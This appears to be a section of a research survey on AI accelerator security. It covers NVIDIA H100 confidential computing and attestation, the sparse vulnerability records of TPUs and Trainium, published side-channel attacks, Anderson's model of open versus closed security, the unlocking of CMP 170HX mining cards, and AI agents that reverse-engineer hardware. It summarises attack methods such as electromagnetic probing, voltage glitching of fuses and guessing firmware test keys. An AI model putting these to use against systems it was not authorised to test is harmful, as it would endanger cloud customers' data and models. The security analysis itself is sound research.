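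Gu and colleagues established this mostly by reading the driver's code and watching it run. That is good evidence that the encryption is there, but weaker evidence that it would survive a determined attack. The firmware on the other end of each exchange is closed, so the team could not look for mistakes in how the GSP or SEC2 checks what it receives. They also used one H100 at a time on a single server, with two driver versions.

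### What the closed code left unanswered

The CUDA route carries what customers most want to protect, including their data, model weights and the code that runs on the GPU. NVIDIA's closed user-mode driver handles nearly all of this work. The researchers intercepted calls to OpenSSL and saw that the driver collects two sets of keys, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. They could not follow what the driver does with each key.

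They therefore described what a secure design should do. For example, large data should go through the copy engines in encrypted form, and the GPU should fetch each program's settings from the staging buffer and decrypt them itself. They labelled this as speculation and put question marks for the CUDA route in their results.

An outsider could narrow the gap without the source code by putting a recognisable pattern in a model's weights and searching the staging buffers for it. Finding the pattern would prove a leak. A failed search would be somewhat reassuring, but it would provide little evidence about smaller items, such as the settings for each program, or about rarely used functions.

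The researchers reached a verdict on all five routes through the open kernel-mode driver, including the three with confirmed leaks, but could not reach one on the sixth route, which runs through closed code. The question marks are not evidence of a flaw there, but counting only confirmed problems would have made the closed route look safe.

Public sources also differ on which processor performs attestation. It is SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents, but the FSP according to a 2023 talk at the company's conference. In a thread about SEC2 on NVIDIA's forum, an NVIDIA engineer wrote that a partition of the GSP signs the messages. The sources may describe different stages of attestation or different versions of the design.

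Gu and colleagues argue that the difference between SEC2 and the FSP doesn't affect security, since both are trusted components. That is reasonable for a customer, but an auditor would need to know which one is used, because that determines which firmware can reach the signing key and therefore most needs checking.

### What attestation proves

Defenders of closed designs can reply that customers don't need to read the firmware themselves, as long as competent people test it and customers know their GPU is running the tested version. Attestation lets customers check the version, which a test report alone can't do.

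The check begins with a secret that NVIDIA builds into each GPU during manufacture. A chain of five certificates links the GPU's identity to NVIDIA, and the customer's software checks with an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked. The software uses its own copy of the root certificate so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. The GPU then produces a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The customer's software compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values and rejects the GPU if any doesn't match.

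A successful check is strong evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released, with the expected settings, but it doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws. An H100 with all the leaks Gu and colleagues found would pass, because the leaks are part of the approved design.

NVIDIA also supplies both sides of the comparison. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the company generates the reference values when it builds the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware, and it hosts them on its own service. The reference files give the records generic names such as Measurement_1. A customer can see that a record matches without knowing what it covers, and users have asked about this on NVIDIA's forum, in threads such as *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

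A valid report can also come from the wrong machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that monitors traffic between a server's CPU and its memory. They used it to extract an Intel attestation key, which let them forge reports for unprotected virtual machines. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as if it came from their own, and applications accepted it while their GPU workloads ran unprotected.

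This attack broke the CPU's protection, not the GPU's, so documentation of NVIDIA's internals would not have prevented it. It also requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks. A customer of a large cloud company with guarded data centres is at less risk than someone renting from an unknown operator. But the attack shows how much the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. The virtual machine holds the customer's data before it reaches the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need a flaw in NVIDIA's design.

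### Testing by people NVIDIA chooses

The H100 has had some outside testing. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced that the chip had passed validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, at Level 2 of four. Corsec is a consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process, so it isn't neutral, but the certificate is public. The validation is useful evidence about the H100's cryptography but much weaker evidence about the firewall or the queue headers, since good encryption doesn't protect data that the driver leaves unencrypted.

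Reviewing the firmware itself would address more of the open questions. Google's security teams published reviews of AMD's confidential computing processor in 2022 and of Intel's equivalent technology in 2023. Gu and colleagues cite both reviews but no comparable one of NVIDIA's GPU firmware. According to Microsoft, AMD was also one of the first companies to try publishing a short audit, in its case of the MI300X GPU line. NVIDIA may have commissioned private reviews, but customers can't evaluate them without seeing the results.

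Kerckhoffs's principle applies here because the driver and the GPU create new keys for each session. Documenting what each key protects would not reveal the keys, although it could help both attackers and reviewers find mistakes in the firmware.

Blackwell, the generation after the H100, will need its own checks. Traffic between H100s working together is unencrypted, which NVIDIA has acknowledged and attributes to performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, but it studies speed and takes the security properties as given. Blackwell's start-up sequence is also different because SEC2 can now start the GSP. Gu and colleagues note that, as of driver version 590, Blackwell still moves data to and from the CPU through staging buffers, so the leaks they found on the H100 are an obvious place to start.

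## What the thin vulnerability record of TPUs and Trainium shows

Researchers have published many attacks on NVIDIA's GPUs but very little about flaws in custom AI chips. Keyword searches on 6 December 2026 found no CVE entry for a flaw in Trainium, in Inferentia (Amazon's chips for running trained models) or in AWS's own code for either. A search of preprints posted since January 2025 for attacks on data-centre TPUs found only papers on other hardware: GPUs, an accelerator inside Intel's CPUs, and the Edge TPU, a small chip Google sells for devices.

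Far fewer outsiders have been able to look for flaws in custom chips than in GPUs, so a thin vulnerability record is not good evidence that the custom chips are safer.

### Amazon's CVE entries

Amazon discloses many flaws in its other products. The tracking site stack.watch counted 233 CVE entries for Amazon in 2026 up to 20 November, compared with 46 in all of 2025. More searching or fuller reporting is a more likely explanation for the increase than a sudden drop in the quality of Amazon's software, so even a long record partly measures how hard people looked. The count also includes flaws in other organisations' software that Amazon uses, such as the nginx web server.

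Vulnerability totals vary a lot between databases. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 280 for AWS in late September 2026, while the database page *AWS — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* listed 61.

Neuron, AWS's software for Trainium and Inferentia, isn't mentioned in the 50 most recent entries on stack.watch, from 27 October to 20 November 2026, or in 30 entries on the other database page, from December 2025 to April 2026. It is also absent from the AWS bulletins from mid-September to late October that thenote.app's *AWS Latest Bulletins* reposted in Chinese. For the months between April and September, the only evidence is from keyword searches, which could have missed an entry.

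AWS publishes CVE entries even for minor products, including recent ones for a quantum-computing library and several small tools for AI agents. This makes Neuron's absence slightly more meaningful, since AWS would probably have published a serious flaw in Neuron if someone had reported one. An older version of Neuron's *Security Disclosures* page has instructions for reporting flaws privately but lists no flaws.

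Amazon's record is no guide to those of Google's TPU, Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA, each of which would need its own count.

### Flaws in the software around the chip

Trainium customers have still had to install security updates, mostly for general-purpose software. In 2023, Oligo Security reported a flaw in TorchServe, a program for running AI models as an online service. AWS (2023) then released patched containers (ready-made software packages) for Neuron as well as for CPUs and GPUs.

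Two years later, the Neuron release notes from AWS (2025) listed two high-severity CVEs in a training container, both from the software kit for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. Another container had critical CVEs. In May 2026, flaws in the Linux kernel affected the machine images that AWS supplies for Trainium and Inferentia, and AWS (2026) told customers to start new machines with an updated image. These flaws would have been just as serious on a computer without an AI chip.

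The closest CVE entry in AWS's own accelerator tools concerns FPGAs, a different kind of chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure. According to AWS (2026), an installation script in its FPGA developer kit raised its own privileges and then read a file from a temporary directory. George Chen, an outside researcher, helped AWS address the problem through coordinated disclosure.

The Neuron driver deserves more attention because it controls the chip directly. AWS listed a "potential double free" among ordinary bug fixes in the driver's release notes. In a double free, a program releases the same memory twice, which can let an attacker corrupt memory. This one occurred when the driver was shutting down, so it may have been impossible to exploit, and the notes give no CVE number for it.

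Similar bugs in the drivers of other AI chips have received CVE numbers. Three examples from 2026 concern neural processing units (NPUs), small AI accelerators for PCs and other devices:

- In March, Cybersecurity Help's *Out-of-bounds write in Linux kernel accel amdxdna driver* (2026) described a flaw in AMD's driver that could let a local user corrupt memory and perhaps run code.
- In June, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53172* (2026) recorded a flaw in the driver for Arm's Ethos-U. The driver accepted region numbers up to 127 for lists with only eight places. Every similar line in that part of the code had the correct limit.
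- In August, AWS's *CVE-2026-20786* (2026) listed a flaw in Intel's NPU driver that could let a local user cause a denial of service.

The AMD and Arm drivers are part of the Linux kernel, whose developers assign CVE numbers to a wide range of bug fixes. AWS releases the Neuron driver itself and assigns CVE numbers for its own products. Some of the difference between these records may therefore come from differences in how organisations classify bugs.

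NVIDIA's driver has many more entries. In June 2026, AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-289* (2026) warned Amazon Linux users about several flaws in the driver, and Vulners' *Important* (2026) links at least nine CVE entries to an update of NVIDIA's open driver from the same day. One update can't establish a total, but it is enough to show that the two records differ greatly.

These nine or more entries concern software, though, and CVE entries are a poor guide to hardware flaws even for NVIDIA. The strongest published Rowhammer attack on its cards has no CVE entry, so on CVE entries alone, NVIDIA's memory would look as sound as Trainium's. NVIDIA also doesn't consider the shared access counters in the GH200 a security issue.

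### What cloud companies announce

A cloud company can often fix a flaw in its own service without customers noticing. AWS sometimes announces such fixes anyway. In October 2026, it disclosed a flaw in Athena, its database query service, that could have let users read details of other customers' queries. AWS had already fixed it on 1 September, and customers didn't have to do anything.

Google also warns customers about hardware flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported on three side channels in AMD server CPUs. Customers had to patch their operating systems, then stop and restart their virtual machines. But AMD made those chips, and Google needed its customers to act. If Google found a TPU flaw it could fix alone, it would have less reason to tell anyone.

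### An attack on the TPU that anyone can buy

The Edge TPU, which comes on small Coral circuit boards, is the closest relative of a data-centre TPU that researchers have attacked. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the structure of neural networks running on it, including hyperparameters such as the type and size of each layer. It did not recover the weights, but someone who knows the structure can build a close copy of a model with less effort.

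Google hasn't disclosed the chip's microarchitecture, instruction set, compiler or operating frequency. The team first looked for the operating frequency. They removed the fan and heat sink, then moved a probe across the chip in a 10-by-10 grid. They looked only above 240 MHz, because other parts of the board use lower frequencies, and found a strong signal at 500 MHz.

They checked this against Google's advertised speed of 4 trillion operations per second. If the chip has a grid of 64 by 64 multipliers, and each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, its speed is

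64 × 64 × 2 × 500 million ≈ 4.1 trillion operations per second.

A map of the 500 MHz signal then showed where on the chip to place the probe.

To identify a network, the researchers recorded the chip's emissions while the network ran. They then ran their own networks on the same chip and, one layer at a time, looked for the layer settings whose emissions best matched the recording.

Earlier attacks relied on a classifier trained in advance, which meant preparing for combinations of layers. A hypothetical network with three layers and 1,000 possible settings for each has a billion combinations, but an attacker working layer by layer would have to try at most 3,000 settings.

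Kurian and colleagues reported that their attack was 99.91% accurate on widely used image-recognition networks, including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50. The missing documentation added several steps for the four-person university team but didn't prevent the attack.

The attacker needs physical access to the chip while it is running and the ability to load other models onto it. Someone who buys a device containing an Edge TPU may have both. A cloud customer can load models but can't put a probe on the chip, and most of the people who could do so in Google's data centres are its own employees.

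The matrix units in recent data-centre TPUs also have 16 times as many multipliers as the team assumed for the Edge TPU, and other parts of the chip work at the same time. The signals might overlap too much to separate, or they might be stronger. Measurements of the Edge TPU, a chip that uses about two watts, don't show which is true.

### Protecting a chip without changing it

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), also from the North Carolina group, proposes a defence for Edge TPUs already in use. Earlier defences require changes to the hardware, firmware or compiler, which device makers can't make to a closed chip. The new one changes only how developers train their models.

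The developer trains several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights. The device chooses a version of each layer at random every time it runs the model. With two versions of each of ten layers, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The random choice makes it harder for an attacker to link the emissions to one set of weights.

The Edge TPU can't follow if-then instructions, so the team had to select versions by arithmetic. The chip multiplies the chosen version by one and the others by zero, then adds the results. The compiler requires fixed weights in convolutional layers, which many image-recognition models use, so the chip has to compute every version and discard all but one. Running time and model size grow in proportion to the number of versions.

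To test the defence, the researchers compared emissions while the chip processed one fixed input with emissions for random inputs:

t = (mean for fixed input − mean for random inputs) / √(variance₁/N₁ + variance₂/N₂)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the fixed and random inputs, and N is the number of measurements. A score above 4.5, ignoring the sign, counts as evidence of a leak. Random weights increase the variances and so reduce the score. In a high-diversity configuration, the defence brought the score below 4.5 for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

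An attacker can partly undo this by taking more measurements. All else being equal, quadrupling the measurements doubles the score. The defence also protects only the weights. It is designed for an attacker who already knows the hyperparameters, so it doesn't prevent the hyperparameter extraction described in *TPUXtract*.

### A leak from saving power

Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) is an AI accelerator that Intel builds into its server CPUs. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that the CPU switches off parts of AMX when programs aren't using it, which Intel had not disclosed. The next AMX instruction has to wait for these parts to switch on again. The researchers found five levels of delay, which depend on how long AMX has been idle and differ by up to 20,000 clock cycles.

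A program can use these delays to detect whether another program on the same core has just used AMX. This can reveal private information about AI models that stop early when they are confident of an answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so a short burst of AMX activity suggests that the input was in the training set.

The team identified training examples with 81% accuracy for a language-type model and over 99% for an image classifier. They could also tell which specialised sub-networks a mixture-of-experts model had used.

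Intel confirmed the findings. In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. The researchers recommend turning AMX off whenever the core switches to another program, which increases power consumption by 2 to 12%.

Power saving is common in AI chips, and Kalyanapu and colleagues expect similar leaks in GPUs and dedicated accelerators. But they tested only AMX, and their attack needs a program running on the same core as the victim. A TPU or Trainium chip could have the same weakness and still be safe from this attack if no two customers ever use it at the same time.

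Intel launched its first server CPUs with AMX in January 2023, and the researchers began reporting the leak that May. Anyone could buy the chip, and programs could use the accelerator directly.

### Why few outsiders study the large chips

Anyone with a cloud account can, in principle, run timing tests on Trainium. AWS (2026) offers Neuron in every region where it rents machines with Trainium or Inferentia chips. Such tests have worked on rented NVIDIA GPUs. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) studied the connection between GPUs in the same machine and built a covert channel that carried over 70,000 bits per second. They also found that activity leaked between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, and used this to identify characters that someone else was rendering in the graphics program Blender.

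Renting rules out physical measurements like those on the Edge TPU, and it makes long experiments such as Rowhammer tests expensive.

Most Trainium customers don't program the chip directly. *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (Hundt, 2026) describes software that runs models written in PyTorch, a popular AI framework, on Trainium. Each layer of software makes it harder to tell which part of the hardware caused a delay. AWS's kernel interface lets researchers program the chip more directly, so microbenchmarks should be possible.

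GPU researchers have also benefited from years of work by volunteers who wanted better drivers for their own graphics cards. A chip that nobody has at home is unlikely to attract many such volunteers.

Cloud contracts may discourage research too. Researchers running a Rowhammer test try to corrupt memory, and the provider may not be able to tell this from a real attack. Researchers who are unsure what their contract allows have good reason to buy a GPU and study that instead.

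Google's first deliveries of TPUs to customers in 2026 widened access, but mainly for large companies. Engineers at these companies may be able to examine the hardware much more closely, but a contract could prevent them from publishing what they find, so the number of known flaws could grow without any change in the public record.

### The protection of having a chip to yourself

Cloud companies often rent out custom AI chips whole, which leaves researchers with fewer attacks to test but also protects customers. If a customer has the whole chip, no other tenant can time its caches, fill its counters or slow down its memory. The attacks on NVIDIA's MIG partitions would be impossible however many flaws the chip had, because they all depend on two tenants using one GPU at the same time.

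The remaining risks include data left on the chip by the previous customer and attacks by the machine's owner. Tenants with separate chips can also share the connections between those chips, as *NVBleed* showed for GPUs. Large TPU and Trainium systems also have fast connections between chips, so these would be a good place to begin testing.

The protection would also disappear if a cloud company started splitting individual chips between customers. Those customers could not learn of the risk from an empty vulnerability record, because researchers would never have had a shared chip to test.

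### What an empty record is worth

How much a customer should conclude from an empty record depends on how likely a flaw was to appear in it. Suppose a chip has k flaws, and researchers find and publish each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the record is empty is then

(1 − p)^k.

To see what this means, imagine two possible chips. One has 20 flaws and the other has two. The customer doesn't know which chip they have and initially considers both equally likely. After seeing an empty record, they should put the chance of having the chip with 20 flaws at

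(1 − p)²⁰ / [(1 − p)²⁰ + (1 − p)²].

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the values of p:

| Chance that researchers publish a given flaw | Chance of an empty record with 20 flaws | Chance of an empty record with 2 flaws | Chance that the chip has 20 flaws, given an empty record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 98% | 45% |
| 5% | 36% | 90% | 28% |
| 20% | 1% | 64% | 2% |

If each flaw has a 1% chance of being published, an empty record lowers the probability that the chip has many flaws only from 50% to 45%, so the customer learns almost nothing from it. An empty record is strong evidence that the chip has few flaws if that chance is 20%.

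Assuming that researchers find flaws independently makes an empty record look like stronger evidence that a chip has few flaws than it is. A team that has built tools for a chip can often find several flaws, but none are found if nobody studies the chip. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody capable has studied the chip, and a 50% chance that someone has studied it well enough to have a 20% chance of publishing each flaw. The average chance of publication is then 10%, and with that value the simple formula gives a 13% chance that the chip has 20 flaws.

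The correct chance that the chip has 20 flaws is much higher, at about 38%. An empty record now has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ = 51% if the chip has 20 flaws and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 82% if it has two, which gives 51 / (51 + 82). The empty record also raises the chance that nobody capable has studied the chip from 50% to 75%.

An empty record can be misleading. NVIDIA's RTX A5000 had no published bit flips in 2025, but that year's Rowhammer method later turned out to work on it.

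For Trainium, p probably differs between software and hardware. Customers run the Neuron driver on machines they control, and AWS publishes flaws even in obscure tools, so the driver's lack of CVE entries is mild evidence that it has few serious flaws. The hardware is probably closer to the first row of the table. Published research has rarely or never applied most methods that revealed flaws in NVIDIA's GPUs to Trainium or data-centre TPUs.

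NVIDIA's longer vulnerability record is likewise weak evidence that its chips are less secure, since many more people have studied them. A customer choosing between a GPU and a custom chip would learn more by asking whether other tenants will share the chip.

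## Whether secrecy slows attackers more than defenders

An undiscovered flaw hurts customers only if an attacker finds it before someone who would report it. Missing documentation slows both, so its effect on security depends on which one it slows more.

### How the effects can cancel out

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, a paper from 2002, modelled this race with a result from software testing. Testers find the easiest bugs first. After ten minutes they may hit a bug that shows up about once in ten minutes. After a million hours they should have found most bugs that show up more often than once in a million hours. The remaining bugs get harder and harder to find. In a large system with many bugs, the rate at which further tests expose a flaw is roughly

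k / t,

where t is the number of hours of testing so far and k depends on the quality of the original design. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate.

Attackers are testers who don't report what they find, so k/t is also their success rate. Suppose secrecy makes flaws λ times harder to find. If it affected only attackers, their rate would fall to k/(λt). But if everyone who tested the system earlier faced the same secrecy, their t hours of work removed only as many flaws as t/λ hours would have with full documentation. The attackers' rate is then

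k / (λ × t/λ) = k / t,

the same as if the documentation were public.

Anderson spelled out the assumptions in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The system must have many independent bugs, testers must find them at random, and the vendor must fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson compared the result to a theorem in auction theory, which says that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold mobile-phone licences under slightly different rules raised very different sums. The theorem is still useful for identifying which conditions to check.

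For GPUs, the doubtful condition is that flaws get fixed. Even for software, a study Anderson cites found that IBM didn't fix mainframe bugs until customers had reported them eight times. Flaws in a GPU's circuits stay in every card already sold, so finding one helps customers only if they can work around it.

### Who does the testing

Vendors also test their own products, with full access to the design. Anderson expected this to matter little for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers would soon do far more than a few dozen insiders, even if secrecy made the outsiders' work 100 times harder. GPU hardware has many users, but only a few small groups publish research on its security, so insider testing could make a large difference.

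The model is easy to extend to include insiders. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose NVIDIA's engineers test a chip for 100 hours with full documents, and outsiders test it for 900 hours. If secrecy slows outside testers by a factor of d and attackers by a factor of a, the attackers' success rate is

k / [a × (100 + 900/d)].

If both slow down fivefold, the outsiders' 900 hours are worth only 180. Together with the insiders' 100, that makes 280 hours of effective testing, and the attackers' rate is k/(5 × 280), or k/1,400. Other assumptions give very different results:

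| Insiders' hours | Outsiders' hours | Slowdown of outside testers | Slowdown of attackers | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | None | None | k/1,000 |
| 100 | 900 | 5× | 5× | k/1,400 |
| 100 | 900 | 10× | 2× | k/380 |
| 900 | 100 | 10× | 2× | k/1,820 |

If secrecy slows outside testers and attackers equally, the result favours secrecy, because insiders lose no time. But if it slows outside testers tenfold and attackers only twofold, attackers succeed 2.6 times as often as they would with public documentation. Secrecy would have to slow attackers more than 5.3-fold to justify a tenfold slowdown for outside testers.

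But if insiders do 900 of the 1,000 hours, the same unequal slowdowns reduce the attackers' success rate by 45%. The case for secrecy therefore depends partly on how thoroughly NVIDIA tests its own chips, which its customers can't see.

An hour of insider testing may also find fewer flaws than an hour of outsider testing. Anderson wrote that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or "research students motivated by glory". If insiders found only a tenth as many flaws per hour as outsiders, secrecy would make almost no difference in the last case. The attackers' rate would be k/200 with secrecy and k/190 with public documentation.

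### One flaw or all of them

Defenders would like to find every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who can use any of them will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so there is about a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

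In this example, the argument favours secrecy. Slowing the defender's testing does little harm because that testing hardly affects the attacker's chances, while a fivefold slowdown means the attacker needs 5,000 hours instead of 1,000. Anderson mentions a related argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that disclosing and fixing flaws may do more harm than good if the flaws are independent. In that case, patched systems are still about as easy to attack, and unpatched ones become trivial to attack.

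The argument is weaker if flaws are related. Banks use cryptographic processors to protect the PINs for cash machines. According to Anderson, the design was obscure and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to it, although some of the manuals were online. The processors therefore looked secure for years, until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

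GPU flaws also seem to be related. After researchers found one component that MIG partitions share, they and others found several more. The security company LevelBlue found a similar pattern in NVIDIA's Windows driver, where the same missing check affected 14 functions. One discovery can help a defender remove a whole group of flaws, so delaying it can leave them all unfixed for longer. The discovery can also help attackers if they make it first.

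### What slows each side

Researchers have to obey the law and usually need results they can publish. Anderson counts legal barriers as a form of secrecy, because a ban on reporting flaws can have much the same effect as a closed design. In February 2003, Citibank won an injunction against reporting cash-machine flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The attempt backfired, as the researchers published their attacks in the days before the hearing and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

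Publishing a finding takes time. Toronto researchers told vendors about their GPUBreach attack before presenting it at a conference, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. Researchers also have to explain why an attack works and preferably test it on several cards, whereas an attacker can stop as soon as it works on the target. Reporting a vulnerability doesn't always lead to a fix, either. According to Anderson, one vendor spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame.

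Well-funded attackers can concentrate on a single component. Anderson compared them to bandits in the Wild West, who can all attack one bank while the sheriff must guard every bank. Volunteers are unlikely to study an obscure driver as thoroughly as an enemy government might. The counter-argument is that a large community usually includes a few people who will do almost any job for very little.

Attackers may also have documents that researchers lack. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and had begun to leak it. The group claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data, including schematics, drivers and firmware, but its claim is not reliable evidence of what the files contained. The leak included certificates for signing software, which criminals used to make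 malware look legitimate.

Any hardware documents in the leak would be most useful for chips that NVIDIA had designed by early 2022. They would help criminals more than academics, who would find it hard to publish work based on stolen files. For those chips, the leak may have made secrecy less of an obstacle to attackers without helping defenders much.

Attackers can also learn about flaws from security updates. LevelBlue compared the driver's code before and after an update and identified several of the flaws it fixed. An attacker who does the same can target customers who haven't installed the update. This works for drivers, but there may never be an update to compare for a flaw in the silicon.

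Secrecy probably stops many less determined attackers, who can try stolen passwords or known software flaws instead of spending months studying a memory controller.

### The unlocking of a mining card

In 2026, several people defeated the undocumented limits on the CMP 170HX, a card NVIDIA launched in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card has the same GA100 chip as the A100, but NVIDIA locked most of its computing power and memory. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reports that the 8 GB version contains about 80 GB of memory.

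For years, owners mostly tried to work within the locked card's limits. Hackaday's *hacking an nvidia cmp 170hx crypto gpu for em sim work* (2024) describes one owner who repaired a card, water-cooled it and used it to simulate electromagnetic fields in circuit boards.

Then three successful methods appeared within about five months. In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University disclosed a flaw in Falcon, the control processor that enforces the limits. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) reports that Pry's method used only software. It did not require opening the card or obtaining NVIDIA's signing keys.

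In September, Krohn (2026) presented a different software method in a conference talk, *FACEB13D exploit*. Krohn's group compared the mining card's firmware with the A100's. They noticed that NVIDIA shipped each piece of code in a production version and a test version, with different keys. They guessed the test key, which let them read NVIDIA's encrypted code and find a flaw in it.

Kate's method, published in November, uses the tiny electronic fuses that NVIDIA blows in the factory to turn identical chips into different products. Nobody can practically restore a blown fuse, so in a secure design, blowing one should only add restrictions, but on the GA100, blowing more fuses could remove them. Kate found that briefly disturbing the chip's power supply let her blow fuses of her choice. She told NVIDIA, then published after another researcher had independently found the same flaw.

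The equipment cost $8, according to *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026). Nine of the ten cards that Kate examined gave the full 80 GB, according to *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* (Ernicke). *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that other owners have since reproduced the result. Kate's cards also have more working multiprocessors than a retail A100 and ran about 18% faster in one test, but Amir (2026) cautioned in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the claim to beat an A100 rests on that single benchmark.

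The limits lasted about five years, but secrecy may be only part of the reason. The end of Ethereum mining left many cheap cards without a use, and AI models gave people a reason to want the cards' memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* put the price of a card at $250. After the software unlock, prices passed $1,000, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*.

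Anderson describes a similar change in motivation in the early 1990s. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put a lot of effort into breaking the encryption. Many more people wanted to break it, although it was no easier to break than before.

The three unlocking methods were not completely independent. Kate built on research by Pry and many others who had studied the GA100. Outsiders had been documenting Falcon for years, and hexkyz (2021) drew on notes by envytools volunteers to explain its components. Files from the 2022 breach may also have helped someone, so the case does not reliably show what people can do without NVIDIA's documents.

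Krohn's talk shows how little an attacker needs to understand about the hardware. Krohn concluded that firmware, not fuses, imposed the limits on memory and computing power. That explanation was good enough to unlock 64 GB. But according to Popular AI, unlocking the last 16 GB on an 8 GB card takes a permanent hardware modification, so the explanation was probably incomplete. An auditor who relied on it might have certified the fuses without testing them.

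The unlocking is good evidence that owners with a strong motive can defeat undocumented protections, but weak evidence about remote attacks. As in Swire's model, the owners could experiment at home for as long as they liked. They had full control of the computer, could afford to ruin a cheap card and were not trying to steal anyone's data. A cloud tenant can't disturb a GPU's power supply. *GPUThor* is much better evidence of the risk from remote attackers, since its attack let an ordinary program take over the computer without physical access.

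Pry's software method may matter more for confidential computing, where the attacker owns the machine. King of Computer Media reports that the paper warned of similar risks on the H100 and Blackwell, whose protection also depends on privileged firmware. That is a good reason to test those GPUs, but all three unlocking methods targeted the older GA100, and none broke confidential computing.

### Reverse engineering by AI

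AI can now do some of the work of reverse-engineering an undocumented processor. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents design experiments, write and repair test programs, and interpret the results. The researchers gave it 26 questions about features that matter for Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a CPU's guesses about which instructions to run next.

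They could check the answers to 16 of these questions on the XuanTie C910, a CPU that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. The system tried each question five times and got 65 of the 80 attempts right (81.3%). The only question it never got right was how far the CPU runs ahead on a wrong guess, which matters a great deal to someone planning a Spectre attack.

The C910's design is public, so the language model might have seen it in training, although the researchers withheld the answers during the test. They also tested the system on a simulated CPU whose settings they could change, where it got 83% of attempts right. When they enlarged one hidden buffer from 8 entries to 16, the system measured the change correctly. On another commercial CPU, the SiFive P550, it reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions, but the researchers had no complete set of answers to check them against.

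The system needed strict rules about evidence. In one test, it found that reading memory took 6.9 cycles per cache line in order and 15.8 in random order. Without the rules, it wrongly concluded that the CPU was prefetching data, or loading it before the program requested it. The rules made the system check whether a line that the program had never touched was already in the cache. It almost never was, so the system correctly concluded that prefetching was off. Across all the C910 questions, the rules raised the success rate from 68.8% to 81.3%. A single agent working without them had a success rate of 17.5%.

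*HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could understand circuit designs. In one task, an agent had to write tests that exposed eight planted defects in a small circuit. With a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in three of five valid runs. With only a chip layout, with all names removed, it succeeded in two of four. Working from the layout took 37 minutes instead of 25, because the agent first had to write software to extract the gates. Scrambling the circuit's structure made no clear difference, but the pilot was too small to detect anything but large effects.

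GPU researchers usually have neither a netlist nor a layout. In the task closest to their situation, the agent could run a simulation of a circuit but not inspect it. The agent succeeded in five of 14 valid runs.

In a separate case study, Claude Opus 5.5 reconstructed a small AI accelerator from its layout in under ten minutes. The copy matched the original in all of more than 250,000 simulated cycles. But the accelerator had only about 1,900 gates, and outsiders would struggle to get the layout of a data-centre GPU.

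Progress has been faster with ordinary software. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026) reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. An agent can automatically check a rebuilt game against the original. GPU firmware is also software, so similar methods might work on it if outsiders can get an unencrypted copy, as Krohn's group did for the mining card.

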